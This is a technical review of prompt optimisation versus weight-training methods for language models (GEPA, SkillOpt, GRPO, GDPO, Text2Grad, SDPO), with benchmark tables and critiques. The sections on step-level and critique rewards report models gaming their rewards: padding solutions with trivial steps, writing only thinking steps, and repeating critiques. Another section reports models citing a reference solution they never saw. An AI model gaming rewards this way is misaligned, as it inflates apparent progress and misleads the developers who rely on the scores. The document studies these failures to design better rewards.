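*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tests GEPA and SkillOpt on two recent reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a "skill", a file of advice that the model reads before each task. An optimising model proposes up to four additions, deletions or replacements at a time, and SkillOpt keeps them only if the edited skill beats the best validation score so far. It also stores rejected edits to make the optimising model less likely to propose them again.

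Both optimisers started from minimal instructions and used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose changes. The table shows word overlap with the correct answer on 500 HotpotQA questions and exact-match scores on 250 MATH-500 problems.

| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
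| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. GEPA returned that prompt unchanged for Qwen, so the two scores are identical. These results are not directly comparable with GEPA's 20-point gain on the same dataset, because the task was different. Agrawal and colleagues' pipeline had to search for the articles, and a better query writer could find more of them. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed, so there was no query writer to improve. The hand-written prompt also lowered the scores, which suggests that no prompt could add much.

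The gains on MATH-500 are statistically solid, but they may not reflect better mathematics. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek passed 18 problems it had failed before and failed four it had passed. In 12 of the 18, the original run had used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer, and the new prompt told the model to output only the answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a format the evaluator didn't accept, such as 106 instead of 106°. This fits Melcer and colleagues' view that prompt optimisers mostly find general advice, including on format. Such gains are useful if the pipeline needs answers in that format, but they are weak evidence of the model's ability to solve harder problems.

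SkillOpt's edits show that feedback can lead to instructions that help with only a few problems. With one edit, SkillOpt instructed DeepSeek to include qualifying phrases in its HotpotQA answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The edit helped DeepSeek match a few validation answers but made many of its other answers too long. The MATH-500 skill included facts that apply to very few problems, such as an identity about distances in a regular octahedron.

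Giummarra and colleagues also estimate how easily luck can make a useless edit look good. If an optimiser tries k edits that make no real difference and keeps the one with the best validation score, its apparent gain will be roughly:

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation across tasks of the new score minus the old one. For SkillOpt on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, σ was 0.24, n was 50 and k was 20. The formula then gives 0.034 × 2.45, or about 8.3 points. It is approximate, and a simulation gave a typical value of 6.2 points. The table compares the formula with the results of all four DeepSeek runs.

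| DeepSeek run | Gain expected from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than luck would produce, and only that gain carried over to the test questions. GEPA's validation gains are measured with a combined score that also counts formatting and completed calls, so they aren't exactly comparable with its test gains. Under the formula, halving the noise takes four times as many validation tasks, so a bigger validation set helps only slowly.

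A large validation gain doesn't guarantee an improvement over the original pipeline either. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's validation score rose by 15.6 points, from 62.0 to 77.6, but its test score was 3.2 points below the one-line prompt's. The different baselines may explain this better than luck does. The validation gain is measured against SkillOpt's starting skill, while the test compares the final skill with no skill at all. If the starting skill was harmful, the edit could have repaired most of the damage and still left the model slightly worse off than with the plain prompt. The final skill's similar scores in validation (77.6) and on the test (78.9) fit this explanation. A developer should therefore always include the original pipeline, without the optimiser's additions, in the final comparison.

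A strong starting prompt also leaves less to gain. In a pilot on HotpotQA that began with a carefully written prompt, GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned the prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits.

### Choosing between text and weights

The choice between rewriting prompts and training weights often depends on the amount of data. GEPA's HotpotQA run needed only 150 training questions and 300 validation questions, so GEPA suits a team with a few hundred examples. If rollouts are cheap enough to run in large numbers, training weights may work better for a skill that is hard to put into words. AIME may be an example, since GRPO gained 10.7 points there and GEPA gained 4.7, though the test has only 30 problems.

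If a model's weights are closed, developers can optimise only the text around it, such as prompts and code. Optimised text can also be reused with other models. A LoRA adapter trained for Qwen3 8B wouldn't work on GPT-4.1 Mini, but prompts that GEPA had optimised with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without any changes. That was a larger gain than MIPROv2, TextGrad or Trace achieved by optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

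Optimising text is usually cheaper than training weights, but the result can cost more to use. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, while their GRPO runs needed one high-end GPU for training and others for the rollouts. But a pipeline has to process its prompt on every call. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt for Qwen increased the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414 and total token use by 63%, even though the answers became shorter. Training weights doesn't lengthen the prompt, so it may be cheaper for a pipeline that handles millions of requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that reusing the stored computation for a repeated prompt reduces the cost of a long prompt.

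A developer who inspects the text can also correct it, for example by deleting the octahedron identity from a skill file. A single lesson is hard to remove from a model's weights. But a developer can't tell what each line of a prompt does just by reading it. Melcer and colleagues' false rule about liar puzzles raised the score, so developers need to test their edits as well as read them.

Developers can combine prompt optimisation with weight training. The GRPO software that Agrawal and colleagues used for their pipelines comes from a project that does both. It usually makes sense to optimise the prompts first, because this takes fewer resources and can fix problems, such as a missing answer format, that would otherwise waste training rollouts.

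## Training weights on separate scores for components and steps

After improving the prompts as far as possible, a developer may still want to train the model's weights. Ordinary GRPO uses one score per rollout. The smallest improvement is to use several scores, each tied to a criterion, module, reasoning step or phrase.

### How adding scores hides differences

Suppose the evaluator for the question-answering pipeline gives each answer one score for correctness and another for following the required format. Developers usually add such scores together and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of two rollouts to show what information this loses.

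On one question, the first rollout fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another question, the first rollout fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 and +1 |

Passing both checks earns no more credit than passing one. (Liu and colleagues get 0.71 instead of 1 because they use the sample standard deviation, but their two rows are also identical.)

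Larger groups preserve more of the differences between totals, since totals of 0, 1 and 2 in the same group get three different advantages. But two rollouts with the same total in the same group always get the same advantage, even if one is a correct answer in the wrong format and the other is a wrong answer in the right format. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this happens with any weighted sum.

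### Normalising each score separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises the scores before adding them:

1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each rollout, with weights if some criteria matter more.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

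Before step 3, the rollout that passes one check now gets +1 and the rollout that passes both gets +2.

GDPO can also distinguish between rollouts with the same total score. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is correct but in the wrong format, four are wrong but in the right format, and three fail both checks.

| Answers | GRPO | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format (1) | +0.77 | +1.65 |
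| Wrong, right format (4) | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Fail both checks (3) | −1.29 | −1.38 |

The correct answer gets more credit because correctness is rarer in this group. That helps if a criterion is rarely met because it is harder, but it would also amplify an occasional mistaken pass from an LLM judge.

Some differences between rollouts still disappear under GDPO. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, two that pass only the first check and one that passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. This is true for each criterion separately, but the two criteria's advantages cancel exactly when added with equal weights. The same happens whenever every rollout in a group passes exactly one of two pass/fail checks.

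### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, scoring format and correctness separately. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. GDPO's gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

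They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, which may be why removing it hurt training so much.

Part of GDPO's advantage on this task could come from the scores' different ranges. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate a plain sum. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because both scores were 0 or 1, one for answering correctly and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME problems.

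| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but training for short answers still made every model less accurate. The loss was smaller with GDPO, and close to zero for the smallest model. Across five sets of mathematics problems and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons but higher accuracy in only ten, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong for accuracy.

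*Two is better than one* (2026) supports the basic idea with a cleaner test. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two rewards and changed only whether the trainer normalised them before or after adding them. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the trainer normalised each reward first, but peaked early and then drifted down when it added the raw rewards. This was probably because the reward with more variance dominated the sum.

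GDPO still produces one final number per rollout. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this is another form of reward weighting, and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

### When one goal is easier than another

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell as they did. To counter this, Liu and colleagues tried giving length a smaller weight on the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

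Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. The model earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still below the original 85.6%. With GRPO, the same change produced 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers.

Liu and colleagues used the conditional length reward again for programming, alongside scores for passing tests and for running without errors. With all three scores, GDPO's pass rates were within a point of GRPO's on four test sets, and GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes on each.

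### Combining the criteria in a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging open-ended work, such as a support bot's replies. An LLM judge usually scores each criterion, and the trainer combines the scores into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard method as a weighted sum of the scores divided by the total of the positive weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes having the judge use the whole rubric to give one overall score. This avoids choosing exact weights but leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the judge.

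With a weighted sum, high scores on easier criteria can offset a reply's serious failure. Suppose a bot writes three replies to a customer, and reply A reveals another customer's address.

| Reply | Safety | Accuracy | Style | Average | Minimum | Zero if unsafe | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | +0.71 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −1.41 |
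| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.70 | +0.71 |

The average ranks A, the unsafe reply, above B because A's style is so good. The minimum catches the safety failure but gives B and C the same score, even though C is more accurate. GDPO does worst here because it ranks A equal to C. It preserves differences between criteria but treats safety as one preference among three.

Setting the reward to zero for unsafe replies and using the average for the rest gives the right order. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two are only partly satisfied, and otherwise uses the weighted sum. A trainer can combine such a rule with GDPO by setting A's accuracy and style scores to zero before normalising, which puts C first, B second and A far behind.

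Giving safety a large weight is a weaker alternative to the zero rule. If safety is pass/fail and has more than half the total weight, every safe reply outscores every unsafe one. But when every reply in a group is unsafe, GRPO still rewards the best-written ones. The zero rule rewards none of them, but the model then learns nothing from that group, so a model that is almost always unsafe may need other training first.

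Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. If a judge's style scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and its safety scores from 0.4 to 0.6, style can move the total four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge correctly separates passes from failures. The paper's method limits the scores before adding them.

Criteria can also depend on one another. A medical reply with the wrong diagnosis might still earn points for clearly explaining the treatment. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) therefore represents the rubric as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on.

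### Training several modules together

GRPO compares outputs from the same prompt, but a pipeline has several prompts, and a module's input can differ between rollouts. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) introduces multi-module GRPO, which forms a separate group for each module and each call to it. For the Madeira question, all the summaries form one group, all the second queries another, and all the answers a third.

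Grouping is harder when a module runs a different number of times in each rollout. Suppose a pipeline keeps searching until it has enough evidence, and its query writer runs once in rollout A, twice in B and three times in C. The group of first calls has three members, the group of second calls has two, and the group of third calls has one. The trainer can discard the incomplete groups, or fill each gap with a randomly chosen call to the same module from the same rollout. If it fills the gaps, A's only query also appears in the second and third groups. Ziems and colleagues filled the gaps in their experiments.

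Every call gets the reward for the whole rollout, so a good summary is penalized when a bad query follows it, and a poor query may get a high reward because it followed an excellent summary. A developer could reward the query writer for the required articles it finds, but Ziems and colleagues deliberately used no scores for individual modules.

They tested the method with two 8-billion-parameter models on three tasks: classifying bank customers' questions, checking claims (HoVer) and protecting private information (PUPA). The table shows scores averaged over three runs.

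| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 prompts | 70.0 |
| Multi-module GRPO | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2 prompts, then multi-module GRPO | 73.4 |

Weight training alone was only 1.2 points better than prompt optimisation. It took an average of 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while the prompt optimiser MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one, so weight training used about 27 times as many GPU-hours.

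Combining prompt optimization with weight training helped most where weight training alone had made little progress. On HoVer, multi-module GRPO raised Llama 3.1's score from 59.5 to only 60.2. When it started from MIPROv2's prompts, it raised the score from 63.4 to 68.3. Ziems and colleagues suggest that better prompts lead to more successful rollouts, which give GRPO more to learn from. On PUPA, however, Qwen3 scored lower with both methods (81.1) than with weight training alone (83.3), though the scores varied considerably between runs.

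One final reward can still teach modules distinct skills. On HoVer, the query writer learned to replace full questions with specific keywords, which suited the search tool. The note-taking module sometimes began to record which facts the search hadn't confirmed, so the query writer could look for them. Ziems and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the changes were.

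Grouping by module may not be the best design either. A version that kept each rollout whole scored 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen3, compared with 71.0 for grouping by module, but it also used a different loss function and had more tuning.

### Scoring each reasoning step

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. It can credit the sound steps before a mistake and give lower scores from the mistake onwards. The main difficulty is getting labels to train it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, a widely used dataset, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems.

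Rahman and colleagues generated labels without people or answer keys. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. These labels produced a slightly better process reward model than labels from a checker that was given the correct answer. Having the answer seems to have biased the checker, which approved flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when the final answer was wrong.

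They then used their process reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Training with the best reward model gave an average score of 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on correct answers. Rewards from a coin flip produced no improvement, so the gain depended on the reward model's judgements. But on each of the two AIME sets, the lead was only 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

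The process reward model explained and judged every step, but the trainer used only its final yes or no. The 47.4% result therefore isn't evidence for giving each step its own reward. A version that judged the steps without explaining them reached 44.1%, so most of the gain came from a more careful verdict.

Rewarding the steps directly creates new ways to cheat. One reward that Rahman and colleagues tested was:

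0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

A wrong solution with three correct steps out of four gets a reward of 0.30. If the model adds 16 trivial but correct steps, the reward rises to 0.38 even though the answer is still wrong. Rahman and colleagues saw models pad solutions this way, append extra solutions, or put everything into a single step. Their remedies include penalties on the number of steps and a format check that allows one final answer with nothing after it.

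*Stop Summation* (2025) found a more extreme case when it added up the step rewards. The model learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper instead gives each step the lowest score among that step and all later ones. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the first three get 0.1, and adding filler can't raise those scores. But if a sound step is mistakenly given a low score, that also lowers the scores of all the steps before it.

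Models can game rewards for critiques in similar ways. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge responses, and rewarded it for writing critiques that matched human ones. When the reward counted how many human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its final judgements got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that compared its critiques with human ones to check for repetition first.

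A conditional reward may help here too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code generation method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program works. This avoids rewarding convincing reasoning that leads to broken code, but it also removes partial credit for failed attempts.

### Turning a critique into rewards on phrases

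Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, convert written criticism into rewards for particular words. Their method has four stages:

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and quotes the good and bad phrases that the critique supports.
2. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotations.
3. The reward model reads each new response. Every token in a good phrase gets +1, every token in a bad phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.
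4. PPO updates the weights. A token's advantage also depends on later rewards, so words that lead up to a bad phrase share some of the blame.

In one example, a model must write a program that checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined in either order to form a balanced string. Its program never tries both orders. An ordinary reward model gives the whole program −2. Text2Grad's reward model identifies the missing check and marks the faulty loop, so those tokens get negative rewards and the others get positive ones. Wang and colleagues report that the model then corrected the loop, while ordinary PPO still failed after several updates.

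Text2Grad beat ordinary PPO on all three types of task they tested:

| Task and measure | PPO | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without GPT-4o's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Programs (average percentage correct) | 62.5 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval 2.0 score) | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The last column shows how much the method depends on good labels. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, Text2Grad did worse than PPO on programs and open questions, and on programs it fell below the untrained model's 61.1%. ROUGE-L also fell, to 0.196, when the labels covered about 70% of the tokens in a summary instead of 30%, apparently because many of the extra labels were on unimportant words.

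On open questions, only 46% of the tokens the reward model marked as bad were bad according to GPT-4o, and the reward model found only 22% of the bad tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a bad phrase is less harmful than marking a good one as bad, since a missed phrase only gives the model being trained less to learn from.

Some criticism is about what a text leaves out, so there is no phrase to penalise. In one of their examples, the critique is that a summary omits the writer's fear of rejection. The reward model can't mark missing words, and the labels instead penalise "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The model being trained never sees the critique, so it receives a penalty on those phrases but no information about what to add. In the bracket example, too, it had to find the missing check by itself. Hübotter and colleagues' method avoids this loss of information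 by showing the model the text of the feedback during training.

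## Training weights on written feedback

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on how written feedback changes the model's own predictions.

### From feedback to token probabilities

One training step works like this:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The environment checks each answer and returns text, such as an error message.
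3. The same model gets the question again, this time with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. It rereads its original answer and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO the student and teacher are the same model, so the version with the feedback is called a self-teacher. The feedback is privileged information, because the student won't have it when users ask questions.

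In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The correct code is `range(1, n)`. Suppose that after the "n", the student gives "+" a probability of 0.60 and the closing bracket 0.30, and that with the feedback these become 0.15 and 0.80. SDPO gives each token this advantage:

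advantage = log(self-teacher's probability / student's probability)

The "+" gets log(0.15/0.60), about −1.39, and the bracket gets log(0.80/0.30), about +0.98. Training therefore makes the "+" less likely and the bracket more likely, even though the model never wrote a bracket there. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero. With GRPO, every token would get zero if every rollout in the group had failed.

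The loss adds up the differences at every position t:

loss = Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ self-teacher(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

In this formula, x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The KL divergence is the average of log(student's probability / self-teacher's probability), weighted by the student's probabilities. It is zero when the student's and self-teacher's predictions match. Training holds the self-teacher's predictions fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

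The self-teacher also needs some protection from the student's mistakes. When it always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy was 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the original weights, and 49.3% with one whose weights slowly followed the student's.

On the Madeira question, feedback that the archipelago's article is missing should make "archipelago" more likely at the point where the query writer named the parish. But SDPO's self-teacher predicts each token from the words the query writer wrote before it, so if a query starts badly, the self-teacher can suggest a better continuation but not a new query from the start.

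### The original results

Hübotter and colleagues' main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts.

SDPO differs from GRPO in what information it uses and in how finely it assigns credit. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues made the credit coarser. The full method gives separate advantages to the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Using only the most likely token at each position lowered accuracy, and averaging the advantages into one number for the whole answer lowered it further. The version with one number per answer still beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from the extra information.

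If another rollout in the group solved the problem, the self-teacher gets that solution as well as the written feedback. The next table compares the two kinds of information.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, including errors | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

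With program output alone, the student did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although the comparison is slightly unfair because these runs were shorter. The output helped when combined with solutions, probably because it covers the problems that no rollout has solved.

Within the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was slight on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger on bigger ones.

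Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score and the self-teacher had to rely on successful solutions. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong one.

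### Testing on new problems

A serious limitation of the programming results is that they don't show whether the model can solve new problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems using half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated on the same problems using all the test cases. The evaluation therefore only shows whether the model's programs for those problems work on new inputs.

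*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a replication that measures both. The researchers, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, trained each model for 200 steps on half of the problems, tested it on the other half, and repeated every run four times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
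|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO greatly improved the three models' performance on problems they had trained on, but none of them did better on new ones. There were only about 65 new problems, so each is worth about 1.5 points and the small losses on the Qwen models could be noise. The loss on Olmo is harder to attribute to noise.

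The replication also explains the original result. After 80 steps, about the length of the original comparison, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models, but with more training GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs for each training problem, which suggests that the models were memorising solutions.

Training on about 65 problems for 200 steps makes memorisation easy, so SDPO might do better with thousands of problems. But training with GRPO on the same problems still improved performance on new ones.

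Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in science and tool use. They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five, which were four sciences and tool use. On the subject used for training, the two methods were nearly equal, averaging 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. Training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects by an average of 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Training on tool use, however, raised accuracy on the other subjects by 0.9 points with SDPO and lowered it by 2.1 with GRPO.

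Hübotter and colleagues had found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO. After training on programming, the model's average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Both findings may be right, because the training tasks and tests were different. A developer still can't assume SDPO will leave a model's other skills intact.

Adhinarta and colleagues then used GRPO to estimate which direction of weight update would raise the reward on the new programming problems, and compared it with the direction of each method's first update. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

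| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO's updates were very consistent from run to run, but they didn't reliably point in a useful direction. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because the comparison covers only the start of training and favours GRPO, which also defined the target direction. Olmo lost the most accuracy on new problems even though its SDPO update pointed slightly in the right direction.

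### Learning from a solution the student won't have

A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), helps explain what can go wrong. Zhao and colleagues proposed it within days of SDPO, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the field (Robert and Qader, 2026). OPSD trains mainly on mathematics, and its self-teacher gets a worked solution instead of an error message. Most of the evidence below is about OPSD, so it applies most directly to SDPO when the feedback includes a solution.

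One danger is leakage, where the student learns to behave as if it had the privileged information. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model they trained with OPSD. The model had only the question, but it wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and later revised its reasoning, citing a supposed conflict with that solution. References to the unseen solution became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell.

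The problem is partly mathematical. Suppose a question has two good solutions that start with different words, A and B, and the self-teacher gets each solution half the time. It gives A a probability of 0.9 when it has the first solution and 0.1 when it has the second. A student without either solution can do no better than 0.5. The remaining difference is:

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

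Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the OPSD loss equals the loss against the self-teacher's average prediction plus the mutual information between the next token and the solution. The student can't reduce the mutual information without access to the solution, but each training example still pushes the student towards one particular solution. These pushes cancel on average, but in practice they can accumulate.

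With a small training set, the student can also reduce the loss by memorising the solution to each question. That would produce the pattern in the replication, with large gains on the training problems and none on new ones.

### When the solution makes little difference

The opposite problem is that privileged information may contribute almost nothing. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before answering. In the usual OPSD set-up, the self-teacher has this mode on and sees the solution, while the student has neither advantage. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two advantages by removing the solution or replacing it with one for a different problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics competitions with thinking off, which was 19.3% before training.

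| Solution in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher with thinking on | Self-teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| One for a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The gain came from the thinking mode, and the correct solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. Students trained this way often wrote long reasoning traces even with thinking off, so they seem to have learned the self-teacher's style.

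In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached the same conclusion in a separate audit of Qwen3 models. When the self-teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, removing the solution raised the student's final accuracy by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The self-teacher can use a solution when it writes its own answer. On 35 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had not solved in 12 attempts, its accuracy in new attempts was 0% without the solution and 59% with it. The models were much worse at finding mistakes in someone else's work. Qiu and Agarwal showed them partial answers that contained an error and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the solution, the models caught only 13–26% of the errors.

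During training, the self-teacher rereads the student's answer instead of writing its own. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake takes reasoning, because the model would have to compare the student's work with the solution. When it rereads, the model only predicts the next token.

They tested this on wrong logic-puzzle answers in which graders had marked the errors. The first column below shows how much more the self-teacher's predictions changed just after an error than after correct passages in the same answer. The second shows the change in the probability of the words the student wrote there. Both are in standard deviations. Useful feedback should make the first number positive and the second negative.

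| In Qwen3-1.7B's prompt | Change in predictions | Change in probability of the student's words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

The solution failed on both measures. The critiques worked, although the small model's own critique had a weak effect. Both critics worked from the same solution, so the critiques helped by presenting its information in a more usable form.

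Each critique contained a quotation of the faulty sentence and the reason it was wrong. Removing the reason mostly weakened the correction, while removing the quotation mostly made it harder for the self-teacher to react in the right place. Feedback for this kind of training should therefore include both.

### Discouraging doubt

A self-teacher with the answer in its prompt is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", or to go back and check a step. Training lowers the probability that the student writes these words, so the student may also stop checking its work. But the student doesn't have the answer, so it may need those checks to catch its mistakes.

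Robert and Qader describe experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped models that don't normally write long reasoning traces. This could explain why early results looked so good, since some of the hesitation that training removes is useless. For example, the GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times on the chemistry question without reaching the right answer.

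Response length alone can't show whether a model has become more efficient or just overconfident. Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety in the model's answers. Robert and Qader cite a case in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The loss outweighs the gain for a coding agent that can run many attempts and keep one that passes the tests.

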